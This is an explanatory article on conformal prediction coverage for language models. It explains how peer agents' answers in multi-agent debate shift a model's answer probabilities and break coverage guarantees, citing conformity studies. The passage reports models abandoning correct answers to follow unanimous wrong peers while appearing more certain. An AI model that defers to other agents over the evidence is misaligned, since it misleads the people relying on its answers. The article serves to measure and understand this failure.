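# Conformal prediction coverage for language models that see other agents' answers

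## How a prediction set gets its coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts an error bound on a predictive model's output. For a question with a fixed list of possible answers, it returns a set of those answers, called the prediction set. Coverage is the share of questions whose prediction set contains the correct answer, and miscoverage is the remaining share. The user picks an error level, α, beforehand, and the method guarantees that miscoverage will not exceed α, so α = 0.10 guarantees at least 90% coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) credits the mathematical framework to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues, and the most widely used variant today, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

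Researchers began to apply the method to large language models in 2023. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, reviewed 106 such studies and found none from before that year. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option letters can serve as its answer probabilities. Ashby and colleagues note that these are often miscalibrated, particularly after the later stages of training that make a model follow instructions, so answers with a probability of 0.90 may be correct far less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction leaves the probabilities unchanged. It uses questions with known answers to measure how low the model's probability for the correct answer tends to fall, and sets a cut-off accordingly.

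### Building the set

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the procedure for a model that is already trained. For multiple choice, the procedure has four steps.

1. Collect n questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. They form the calibration set.
2. For each of them, take the probability the model gives to the correct answer and subtract it from one. The result is the score, a number saying how badly an answer fits. It is near 0 when the model is sure of the correct answer and near 1 when the model gives that answer almost no chance.
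3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new question, compute the score of every option and keep each option whose score is at or below the value from step 3.

Because the score is one minus the probability, step 4 keeps every answer whose probability reaches a certain minimum, called the cut-off. A lower cut-off gives larger sets. Other scores produce sets of different sizes, but the guarantee holds for all of them.

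An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. There are 19 calibration questions. On the one where the model did worst, it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.04; on the next worst, 0.12; on the other 17, more than 0.12. The two highest scores are therefore 0.96 and 0.88. At α = 0.10 the rank is ⌈20 × 0.90⌉ = 18, the 18th of the 19 scores is 0.88, and the cut-off is a probability of 0.12. Now a new question arrives with four options, and the model, answering alone, spreads its probability like this:

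| Answer | Probability | Score | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | no |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |

The set is {A, B}. It contains the correct answer, A, so this question counts as covered. Applying the rule does not require knowing the correct answer, which would be unknown in actual use.

The "n+1" in step 3 matters most when the calibration set is small. Rank 17 would cover 17 of the 19 calibration questions (89%), which is close to the target, but it would guarantee only 17/20 (85%) coverage for a new question. With eight calibration questions and α = 0.10, the formula gives rank 9, but there are only eight scores. The procedure then keeps every option, so the guarantee still holds but the set is useless.

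### The rank argument

We can draw a conclusion about a twentieth question from 19 old ones with a few lines of reasoning and one assumption.

If someone knew the correct answer to the new question, its score could be added to the 19 calibration scores, making 20. As long as the new question is the same kind of question as the old ones, the new score has a 1/20 chance of taking each place when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. The prediction set misses the correct answer only when the new score exceeds the 18th-lowest calibration score, which means that it ranks 19th or 20th. The probability of that is 2/20, the 10% that α allows.

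For any n and α the same count gives

P(the set contains the correct answer) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α,

where the inequality holds because k is (n+1)(1−α) after rounding up. Ties between scores can only raise the probability, since "at or below" then lets in more cases; Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove the rank inequality in that general form. Without ties there is also a ceiling. Coverage cannot exceed 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so with 1,000 calibration questions it lies within about a tenth of a percentage point of the target.

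The argument does not depend on any fact about the model, so a poor model keeps the guarantee but produces larger sets. Suppose a model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 on every question. Every calibration score is then 0.75, the cut-off is a probability of 0.25, and every set holds all four answers. Coverage is 100%, but the sets do not help identify the correct answer. The sets from a confident but wrong model can be almost as uninformative. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 on three of the 19 calibration questions, the cut-off drops to 0.001 and almost any option is included. Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that the guarantee holds whatever the score function, but that the score function largely determines whether the sets are useful.

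The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and test cases together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this condition. So do questions drawn without replacement from a fixed question bank, although these draws are not independent, since each one changes what is left. Calibrating on school science and then answering questions about contract law would violate it. Language data rarely meet the condition exactly. Ashby and colleagues call natural language "inherently sequential and non-exchangeable" and treat the assumption as a mathematical approximation.

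The ranking orders scores, however, and each question's score depends on the model. If the questions are exchangeable and one fixed rule turns each question and its correct answer into a score, the scores are exchangeable too. The scores may no longer be exchangeable if the rule changes after calibration, even if the questions were well shuffled. A new version of the model would change the rule, as would text added before the question that alters the model's probabilities. Checking only the questions, such as their subject, difficulty or source, would not reveal the change.

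### What 90% coverage leaves open

The 90% is an average, first of all over calibration sets. Any single calibration set has its own long-run coverage, which may be above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates show that, when the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For the 19 questions of the example that is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.065. Roughly one draw of 19 questions in twelve would leave the true coverage below 80%, so 19 questions are far too few to issue a guarantee on. With 1,000 questions, the size Angelopoulos and Bates recommend as a rule of thumb, the coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

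The 90% is also an average over questions, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is stronger, because it requires the set to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time for any given input. The two can differ greatly. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A procedure that always covers group A and never covers group B has 90% marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall. Those forecasts could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients.

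If the groups are known in advance and every new case arrives with its group label, calibrating separately within each group restores the promised coverage rate in each of them, but leaves a smaller calibration set for each cut-off. Conditional coverage is a stronger guarantee that requires the promised rate at every individual input. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by earlier authors that, for numerical answers, a method with conditional coverage under every possible data distribution must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a multiple-choice version, in which every option, right or wrong, must enter the set with probability at least 1 − α at almost every such input.

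Relaxing the requirement to 90% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the questions does not help much. A crude way to meet it is to run the ordinary procedure at α = 0.01. Misses then make up at most 1% of all questions, so even if they all fell into a single subgroup of the minimum size, that subgroup would still have 90% coverage. However, the prediction sets become very large. Barber and colleagues prove, again for numerical answers, that no method that meets the requirement for all such subgroups and all distributions does essentially better than this kind of crude solution.

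Under a 90% coverage guarantee, singleton sets, those with exactly one answer, can be correct less than 90% of the time. Suppose that a system handles 100 questions, its sets include the correct answer for 90 of them, and it returns a singleton on 40. All ten misses may be singletons, in which case only 30 of the 40, or 75%, are correct. This matters for any system that acts on singletons without asking a person. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system and limits its guarantee to the coverage of sets, claiming nothing from it about single questions, subgroups or the accuracy of singletons.

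### Agents that read each other's answers

Wang and colleagues' system is one of a growing number in which several language models, called agents, work on the same question and see what the others have said. In a debate, each agent answers, reads the other agents' answers, and answers again, for a fixed number of rounds. In a review, one agent comments on another's answer before it becomes final. Developers adopted debate to make answers more accurate, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness when the agents have read each other's answers, because an agent may give up its own answer merely to match the others. Psychologists call this conformity. Solomon Asch's classic 1956 monograph documented it in people who each faced a unanimous wrong majority alone, and *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) connects his findings to the readiness of language models to go along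 with opinions they are shown. In Wang and colleagues' debates, the agents ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions on which they had at first disagreed.

Peer influence of this kind does not necessarily weaken the coverage guarantee. Wang and colleagues compute their scores from the probabilities that the agents state during the debate, and they set a separate cut-off for each round. Calibration questions and new questions go through the same debate, so conformity affects the probabilities for both in the same way. The rank argument therefore holds as long as the questions are exchangeable and the debate procedure stays the same, even when the agents agree on a wrong answer.

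Hu and Su consider a different order of events realistic. A developer calibrates the model on its solo answers, meaning the probabilities it gives before it sees any peer's answer, and fixes the cut-off. The model then works among other agents, and its prompt includes a peer transcript, the text showing what those agents answered. In the 19-question example, the cut-off stays at 0.12 because it came from solo answers. The 0.55 on the correct answer was also a solo probability, and the rank argument doesn't determine what it will be after the model reads several peers who all prefer B. Hu and Su tested open-weight models on fabricated transcripts in which every peer gave the same wrong answer, and found that coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Anyone who issues or relies on such a guarantee therefore needs to know how reading peers' answers affects coverage when the cut-off comes from solo answers.

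## Measuring coverage when peers give a wrong answer

A developer who has set a cut-off on solo answers can measure how peers affect coverage by asking every question twice, first without peer answers and then with them, and applying the same cut-off both times. The questions stay the same, so any difference in coverage comes from changes in the model's probabilities. Hu and Su's experiment works this way, and anyone with access to a model's answer probabilities and enough questions with known answers can repeat it.

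### The test step by step

1. Show the model each question and its options without any peer's answer, and record the probability of every option. These are the solo probabilities.
2. Show the same question followed by six one-line answers from invented peers, and record the probabilities again.
3. Repeat step 2 for each peer condition, changing only what the peers answer or who they are.
4. Divide the questions at random into a calibration set and a test set, and compute the cut-off from the solo scores of the calibration set.
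5. Apply that cut-off to the test questions, once with their solo probabilities and once with the probabilities from each peer condition. Measure the coverage each time.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 2,000 random divisions, or splits, and average the results.

The solo coverage in step 5 checks the calibration. At α = 0.10 it should be close to 90%, and if it is not, the peer conditions have no sound baseline. Step 6 keeps the result from depending on one lucky or unlucky split.

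In Hu and Su's unanimous-wrong condition, all six peers give the same incorrect answer. In the unanimous-correct condition they all give the correct answer, and in the mixed condition they disagree. Each condition has two versions, one with six ordinary names and one in which one peer also has a senior role, such as lab supervisor or committee chair. Each peer line consists of a name and a short statement without a reason, such as "I would go with B". Hu and Su draw the statements from ten interchangeable wordings, so the result does not depend on one phrase.

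Hu and Su do not specify how the peers' answers were split in their mixed condition. An earlier study that shares an author with theirs, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), tested the same four models with six simulated peers. In its mixed condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer had the most support.

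The core run used four open-weight models from 2024, whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each has 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

Hu and Su repeated the test with three random seeds, changing only the invented peer transcripts and keeping the questions and solo answers fixed. The spread between seeds therefore measures how much the result depends on the names and wordings in the transcript, but not how much it would vary with new questions.

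### Average coverage

At α = 0.10, Hu and Su found the following marginal coverage.

| What the model saw | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 90.0% |
| Six peers with the same wrong answer | 73.9% |
| Six peers who disagreed | about 94% |
| Six peers with the correct answer | about 94% |

When the peers are unanimously wrong, results across the three seeds have a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, so the choice of names and phrases hardly matters.

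Giving one speaker a senior role also makes little difference. Qu and colleagues found a similar result when they measured changed answers instead of coverage. With six wrong peers and no role labels, the models abandoned 62.9% of their initially correct answers, and adding one label raised that to 65.0%. The label had more effect when the peers disagreed, raising the rate from 15.6% to 20.6%.

The 94% figures show that reading peers' answers does not always lower coverage. When peers name the correct answer, its probability tends to rise, so it clears a cut-off set without that help on more questions. This probably explains the mixed condition too, if Hu and Su divided the answers as Qu and colleagues did. A tester should therefore not treat the mixed condition as a milder version of the unanimous-wrong condition. The two conditions also partly control for prompt length, since they add the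 same six lines as the unanimous-wrong condition without lowering coverage.

The 73.9% is an average over models as well as questions, so a particular model's coverage may differ widely from it. Hu and Su used one cut-off for all four models, and the models' coverage when peers gave a wrong answer ranged from 37.5% to 99.3%. Giving each model its own cut-off narrows that range considerably.

### Coverage by task

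Hu and Su also ran a wider test on six models and seven task types, using two of the three seeds. They added the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5 to the models. To the tasks, they added MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions from many subjects) and four reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) on geometric shapes, logical deduction, the timing of events and tracking shuffled objects. Coverage averaged 69.8% when all peers gave the same wrong answer.

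The table gives two drops in coverage for each task. Hu and Su measure the drop from the 90% target. The last column is the task's solo coverage minus its coverage when peers are wrong.

| Task | Solo coverage | Coverage with wrong peers | Drop from the 90% target | Drop from solo coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 84.7% | 5.3 points | 11.9 points |
| BBH, four tasks | 90.3% | 65.7% | 24.3 points | 24.6 points |
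| MMLU-Pro | 87.7% | 62.3% | 27.7 points | 25.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | 85.5% | 70.7% | 19.3 points | 14.8 points |

Solo coverage varies by task because all tasks share one cut-off, and the 90% guarantee applies only to the mixture of tasks. Solo coverage is above the target on ARC-Challenge and below it on TruthfulQA, so the drop from the target understates the peers' effect on ARC-Challenge by more than half and overstates it on TruthfulQA. With wrong peers, coverage on TruthfulQA is 19.3 points below 90%, but the peers account for only 14.8 of those points. Reports of this test should give both the drop from the target and the drop from solo coverage, or at least state the baseline.

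The rows are consistent with the overall result. The four BBH tasks make up 40% of Qu and colleagues' pool of 2,500 questions, and the other three datasets make up 20% each. With those weights, average coverage in the table is 90.1% solo and 69.8% when peers give a wrong answer.

Hu and Su call the effect larger in the wider run, where coverage under wrong peers averages 69.8%, compared with 73.9% in the core run. But the models and the shared cut-off changed along with the tasks, so these two figures alone don't show that the effect grows with wider testing. On ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, the two datasets in the core run, coverage under wrong peers is higher in the wider run, averaging 77.7%. The lower overall figure comes from BBH and MMLU-Pro.

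Difficulty is one possible reason tasks differ. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters with four peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer. They used MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro that covers 57 subjects. The models gave up more of their correct answers in subjects where their solo accuracy was lower, with a correlation of −0.92 across subjects. ARC-Challenge fits this pattern because it has the highest solo coverage and the smallest drop. TruthfulQA does not fit it well because it has the lowest solo coverage but a smaller drop than BBH or MMLU-Pro.

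### Coverage by solo confidence

A task's average can still hide large losses on some of its questions. Hu and Su looked for such losses with a pooled predictor, which averages the answer probabilities of the four core models and treats the result as one model. They ranked the questions by the pooled predictor's solo probability for the correct answer, divided them into bands from lowest to highest, and measured coverage in each band. The figures come from one seed. The last column is the change in coverage multiplied by the band's share of the questions.

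| Band by solo probability of the correct answer | Share of questions | Solo coverage | Coverage with wrong peers | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% | +1.0 points |
| Second-lowest tenth | 10% | 87.3% | 47.4% | −4.0 points |
| 20th to 40th percentile | 20% | 100.0% | 70.7% | −5.9 points |
| 40th to 70th percentile | 30% | 100.0% | 84.3% | −4.7 points |
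| Above the 70th percentile | 30% | 100.0% | 97.3% | −0.8 points |
| All questions | 100% | 90.1% | 75.7% | −14.4 points |

The bottom row is the weighted average of the bands, and it matches the marginal coverage Hu and Su report for the pooled predictor. Its 75.7% differs from the 73.9% above because the pooled predictor averages the models' probabilities before applying a cut-off, while the 73.9% comes from applying the cut-off to each model and then averaging the coverage.

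Most of the solo column follows from how the bands are defined. At α = 0.10, the cut-off lands near the tenth percentile of the solo probabilities, so questions well above that point are covered by construction. The cut-off varies from split to split. When it falls in the lowest tenth, a few questions in that band are covered, and when it falls in the second-lowest tenth, a few in that band are not. Coverage in these bands is therefore 13.4% and 87.3% instead of 0% and 100%.

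When peers give a wrong answer, coverage in the second-lowest tenth falls by almost 40 percentage points. On these questions, the model answering alone gave the correct answer just enough probability to clear the cut-off, so a moderate loss drops it below. In higher bands, the same loss lowers coverage less, and in the top band coverage hardly changes.

Wrong peers seem to improve coverage in the lowest band. On a typical question in this band, the pooled predictor alone is already confident in a wrong answer and gives the correct one a probability of only 0.006, which leaves almost no room for it to fall. When the peers push a wrong answer, probability moves away from the wrong answer the predictor had favoured. Most of it goes to the peers' answer, but in 63% of these questions a little also goes to the correct one, and for some that is enough to clear the cut-off. Coverage is still very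 poor at 23.6%, so this rise does not count as protection.

The choice of bands affects how serious the problem appears. If a tester reported the lowest fifth of the questions as one group, its coverage would fall from about 50% to 35.5%. That drop of roughly 15 points is close to the overall average. The gain in the lowest tenth would hide much of the 40-point loss in the next tenth. A test report should use bands narrow enough to separate questions just above the cut-off from those below it.

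Peer pressure concentrated on a small share of questions can greatly reduce coverage there while barely changing the average. With a cut-off set from its own solo scores, Gemma-2-9B has 90.0% coverage alone and 90.1% when its peers unanimously give a wrong answer, so a developer who checked only the average would pass it. But coverage falls from 86.6% to 70.6% on the tenth of questions just above the cut-off, and gains on other questions offset this loss in the average.

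The band figures are much less precise than the averages. Across the 2,000 splits, the pooled predictor's coverage under wrong peers has a standard deviation of 7.0 points overall and 21.0 points in the second-lowest tenth. Solo coverage in that tenth varies nearly as much, with a standard deviation of 20.2 points. The spread is large partly because each tenth holds few questions. This seed has 1,200 question–model pairs for the four core models, or 300 questions, so each tenth holds about 30, and only those in the test set count in any one split. The shifting cut-off also adds to the spread.

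Running more splits would not help, because they all reuse the same 300 questions. The safest reading of the 47.4% is "about half". The overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because the loss shrinks steadily from band to band above the cut-off.

### Invented peers and live ones

Hu and Su's paper is a September 2026 preprint, and most of the evidence about its limits comes from studies of models changing their answers. Those studies can show which features of a test matter, but not what the coverage is, because a model can change its preferred answer while the correct one stays in the prediction set.

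It is uncertain what the six peer lines measure. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the speakers and kept the text. Their six models, which include the four in Hu and Su's core run, answered a question, read an inserted block and answered again. When the block contained six unattributed lines stating that a particular wrong answer was correct, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. Attributing the lines to numbered persons lowered the rate to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%. The rate was 10.3% after a simple request to double-check and 19.7% after six neutral reminder lines.

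Much of what looks like deference to peers may therefore be a reaction to repeated text. Added text can still break the coverage guarantee, whether or not it looks like a group of agents. In the same experiments, a wrong answer presented as a retrieved reference had an even larger effect, at 80.4%.

Adding a condition in which the model sees the question again with neutral text and no peer answers would let a tester separate the effect of the peers' answers from the effect of asking again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of GPT-4o to reconsider questions on which the copies had disagreed. The copies changed 37% of their answers without seeing any peer answers. Across models, the rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark.

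In Hu and Su's unanimous-wrong condition, every invented peer is wrong on every question. In a working system, all peers are wrong on only some questions, so the 73.9% coverage under that condition does not predict the system's average coverage. If coverage were 73.9% on those questions and 94% on the rest, the average would stay above 90% until all peers were wrong on about one question in five.

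That calculation is probably too optimistic. Live agents are most likely to agree on a wrong answer when a question is hard, and coverage under wrong peers is worst when the solo probability on the correct answer is low, as it tends to be on hard questions. Debate also makes unanimous errors more common. *Who Convinced Whom* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared live debates among three copies of the same model with runs in which the copies reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. Across three open-weight models, debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. It also made the answers slightly more accurate than an initial majority vote, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase in unanimous errors.

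Live agents usually explain their answers, whereas Hu and Su's peers only state them. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning generally influences models more than its bare answer, though this varies by model. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, the difference was small. Models gave up 22.8% of their correct MMLU answers when peers gave no reason and 24.9% when peers added a one-line reason. The share fell to 18.6% when peers claimed to be certain.

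Peers' reasoning can also correct mistakes. Hao and colleagues counted 487 cases in which GPT-4o kept its answer after seeing only its peers' answers but adopted one of theirs after reading their reasoning. It went from right to wrong in 166 of these cases and from wrong to right in 146. We cannot tell from Hu and Su's test whether full arguments would make coverage better or worse.

### How many peers, which questions and which models

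Hu and Su always show six peers and leave the effect of the number of wrong peers to future work. Evidence on how often models change their answers suggests that testing should start with one wrong peer. Hussain and Nielbo's models gave up 11.2% of their correct MMLU answers when one peer was wrong, about half the share they gave up when four were. On GPQA, a benchmark of harder science questions, they gave up 36.5% with one wrong peer and 54.8% with four.

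Studies disagree about whether one correct peer makes a model less likely to adopt a group's wrong answer. Replacing a unanimous wrong group with a wrong majority and one correct dissenter lowered Hussain and Nielbo's MMLU rate from 22.8% to 15.3%. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models and found no such drop when the correct peer belonged to the same group as the majority. They also found that meaningless group labels had an effect. The models adopted the answer of seven wrong peers in 13.3% of cases without labels, but in 4.2% when the prompt assigned the model to a blue group and the peers to a green one. Hu and Su identify peers only by first names and occasional job titles, which covers a small part of this range of conditions.

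The 13.3% is also far below the 62.9% that Qu and colleagues measured with six wrong peers. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, and a gap that large is a good reason not to apply one system's coverage figure to another.

Hu and Su use only multiple-choice questions, which makes it easy to check whether a set contains the correct answer. With free-form answers, a tester would first have to decide which wordings count as the same answer. Models may also be easier to sway when answers are free-form. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, a unanimous wrong group overturned 71.0% of correct answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without options, although those questions also differ from MMLU in difficulty and in how far a model can work out the answer. When Hu and Qu hid the options on their own questions for two of their models, the rate was 75.4%.

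The choice of models is the hardest of the study's limitations to judge. Hu and Su's core results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that are about two years old, and their largest model has 32 billion. Size alone is a poor guide to how newer models would behave. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often 23 models abandoned a correct MMLU answer when a group gave a wrong one. The share ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% and had no relation to the number of active parameters, but models that were more accurate on their own abandoned fewer correct answers.

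Other participants' answers can also sway more capable models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose a word to complete a sentence, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. If the model sometimes wrote that word unprompted, the word's share of the choices rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten, and most of the increase had appeared by five. If the word clearly altered the meaning of the sentence, the model's choices hardly changed.

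These sentences often allow more than one sensible word, so a shift is not necessarily an error. The study also did not measure coverage, but it suggests that the choice of wrong answer matters as much as the number of peers who give it. A test that uses only far-fetched wrong answers could make a model look safer than it is.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou had to estimate the answer distributions by repeated sampling because these models do not provide them. Hu and Su's score requires the probability of each option, so a developer needs another way to get these probabilities before running their test on such a model.

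## Why coverage falls when the question stays the same

In the 19-question example, the cut-off was a probability of 0.12. The model answering alone produced the set {A, B}, which contained the correct answer, A. Suppose that the model sees the same question again, this time followed by six peers who all choose B, and that its probabilities change like this:

| Answer | Probability alone | Probability after reading the peers | In the set at cut-off 0.12? |
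|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.55 | 0.09 | only when alone |
| B (the peers' answer) | 0.30 | 0.86 | both times |
| C | 0.10 | 0.03 | no |
| D | 0.05 | 0.02 | no |

The prediction set is now {B}, which contains only the wrong answer, although the question, the correct answer and the cut-off have not changed. The set is also smaller, which a user would normally take as a sign that the model is more certain.

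A's score, one minus its probability, has risen from 0.45 to 0.91. Only one of the 19 calibration scores, 0.96, is higher, so the new score ranks 19th of 20 and the set misses the correct answer. By the rank argument, such misses occur on at most 10% of questions if the model produces all 20 scores in the same way. Here it produced 19 of them alone and the twentieth after reading its peers' answers, so the new score could rank in the top two on more than 10% of questions.

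Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift, meaning that the distribution of questions stays the same between calibration and use, but the surrounding context (here, the peer transcript) changes the distribution of the score for a given question. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) reports similar shifts when only a model's temperature setting or numerical precision changed.

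Wang and colleagues' debates involve no score-mechanism shift, because their calibration already includes the peers' answers. Such a shift can lower coverage, raise it, or leave it unchanged.

### Questions that leave and enter coverage

For a fixed cut-off, each question falls into one of four groups, depending on whether its prediction set contains the correct answer when the model answers alone and whether it does after the model reads its peers' answers. The table shows these groups for the case where the peers are unanimously wrong, using one of Hu and Su's three runs and counting each question once per model. Hu and Su report the 19.8% and 3.2% figures, and the other cells follow from the coverage rates in the same run.

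| | Covered with wrong peers | Not covered with wrong peers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered alone | 70.3% | 19.8% | 90.1% |
| Not covered alone | 3.2% | 6.7% | 9.9% |
| Total | 73.5% | 26.5% | 100% |

The model covers 70.3% of questions both solo and with wrong peers, 19.8% only solo, and 3.2% only with wrong peers. Coverage therefore falls from 90.1% solo to 73.5% with wrong peers, a drop of 16.6 percentage points. The average drop over the three runs is 16.1 points.

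This subtraction is the whole proof of the first part of Hu and Su's Proposition 1. In symbols, let s₀ be a question's score when the model is alone, s₁ its score after the model has read its peers, and τ the highest score that still enters the set (one minus the cut-off). Then

solo coverage − coverage with peers = P(s₀ ≤ τ < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ τ < s₀).

The coverage gap is the share of questions that lose coverage minus the share that gain it. This holds for any two sets of scores on the same questions, whatever caused them to differ. The match between the counts and the measured gap therefore confirms the arithmetic but gives no evidence about why the scores changed.

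Both percentages are shares of all questions. One sentence in Hu and Su's paper describes the 19.8% as a share of the covered questions, but that would not match the measured gap. The loss is 22% of the covered questions.

The same counts explain why coverage rises under other peer conditions.

| What the peers answer | Questions that leave coverage | Questions that enter coverage | Change in coverage |
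|---|---|---|---|
| All give the same wrong answer | 19.8% | 3.2% | −16.6 points |
| They disagree | 2.0% | 6.1% | +4.1 points |
| All give the correct answer | 3.9% | 7.3% | +3.4 points |

Some questions lose coverage after a model sees its peers' answers, even when every peer is correct. The added text itself may cause this, regardless of which answer it supports. In Hu and Qu's experiments, models abandoned 16.2% of their correct answers after six named peers endorsed them. This rate falls between the rates after a simple request to double-check and after six neutral reminder lines.

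Coverage also has much more room to fall than to rise. At α = 0.10, the model alone leaves about one question in ten uncovered, so peers can add at most about ten points but could in principle remove ninety. When peers are unanimously correct, about three-quarters of those uncovered questions become covered, but this adds only 7.3 points before subtracting the questions that lose coverage.

Hu and Su link the direction of the gap to an earlier finding that models are easier to mislead than to correct. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the share of correct answers that models abandoned was 47.3 percentage points higher when peers were unanimously wrong than when peers were mixed. The share of wrong answers that models corrected was only 18.8 points higher when peers were unanimously correct than when they were mixed. But this asymmetry concerns the model's preferred answer, and a question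 can count as covered even when the model prefers a wrong answer. In Hu and Su's core run, the correct answer needed a probability of only about 0.0004 for the question to be covered.

### Why only the cut-off matters

A change in the correct answer's probability affects coverage only if it crosses the cut-off for inclusion in the prediction set. With a cut-off of 0.12, the set still contains the correct answer if its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.13, but not if it falls further to 0.11.

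The same holds for a whole test. A curve can show, for every possible score, the share of questions with that score or a lower one. Coverage is the height of this curve at τ. The scores change when the model sees its peers' answers, which gives a second curve, and the loss of coverage is the vertical distance between the two curves at τ. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) also describes the loss this way. Gaps between the curves at other scores don't affect coverage.

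The second part of Hu and Su's proposition follows directly. If the curve with peers is no higher than the solo curve at τ, coverage with peers is at most 1 − α, apart from a small rounding error from the finite calibration set. With unanimously wrong peers, they found that the curve was no higher than the solo curve at any threshold, so no other threshold would have produced a gain for the four models together. Coverage exceeded solo coverage at only 17% of thresholds with mixed peers and 28% with unanimously correct peers, so the gains at α = 0.10 depend on the threshold.

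Average changes in probability can be misleading for the same reason. Across Hu and Su's three runs combined, peers' wrong answers lowered the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the correct answer by an average of 0.384, yet its coverage was 99.3%. Mistral-7B's average drop was smaller, at 0.226, but its coverage was only 68.4%. Even after seeing its peers' answers, Llama rarely gave the correct answer a probability below the shared cut-off of about 0.0004. Mistral had already given many correct answers almost no probability before it saw any peer answers.

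### Changed answers and lost coverage

Most studies of conformity count how often a model changes its answer. Two variations on the example, again with a cut-off of 0.12, show that an answer can change without a loss of coverage, and vice versa.

Suppose A, the correct answer, falls from 0.55 to 0.20 while B rises from 0.30 to 0.75. The model's top answer changes from A to B, but the prediction set is still {A, B}, so the question is still covered.

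Now suppose the model preferred B from the start, with 0.60 on B and 0.25 on A, and the peers' answers move these to 0.88 and 0.08. The model answers B both times, so counting changed answers would show no effect. But the prediction set has shrunk from {A, B} to {B}, so it no longer contains the correct answer, A.

With four options, the most probable answer always has a probability of at least 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.12 never excludes it. A question can therefore lose coverage only if the model's most probable answer ends up being wrong. If that answer did not change, the model was wrong from the start. Studies that follow only initially correct answers, as Qu and colleagues do when they measure harmful changes, leave out losses on questions the model initially got wrong.

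Hu and Su found that the two measures nevertheless track each other closely when peers are unanimously wrong. One likely reason is that when Hu and Qu's models abandoned a correct answer, they were usually confident in the wrong one. If the wrong answer has a probability above 0.88, the correct one must fall below a cut-off of 0.12.

With a very low cut-off, a model can change its answer often without losing coverage. In Hu and Su's test, Llama changed its answer on 49.3% of questions, but its coverage stayed at 99.3%. With a higher cut-off of 0.0126, computed from Llama's solo answers, coverage with the same peers was about 72%. Calculating coverage from a flip rate therefore also requires the cut-off and the probabilities near it.

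### How much influence is enough

Hu and Su also estimated how coverage would decline if the peers' effect grew gradually. They had two measurements for each question, one without peers and one with six wrong peers, and calculated intermediate values from these. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct answer:

log-odds at t = (1 − t) × solo log-odds + t × log-odds with six wrong peers.

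At t = 0 the model answers alone, and at t = 1 it shows the full measured effect. In the 19-question example, the correct answer starts at 0.55, reaches about 0.26 at t = 0.5, and drops below the cut-off of 0.12 at t ≈ 0.87. Applying the formula to every question and counting the covered ones at each t gives a dose-response curve for coverage.

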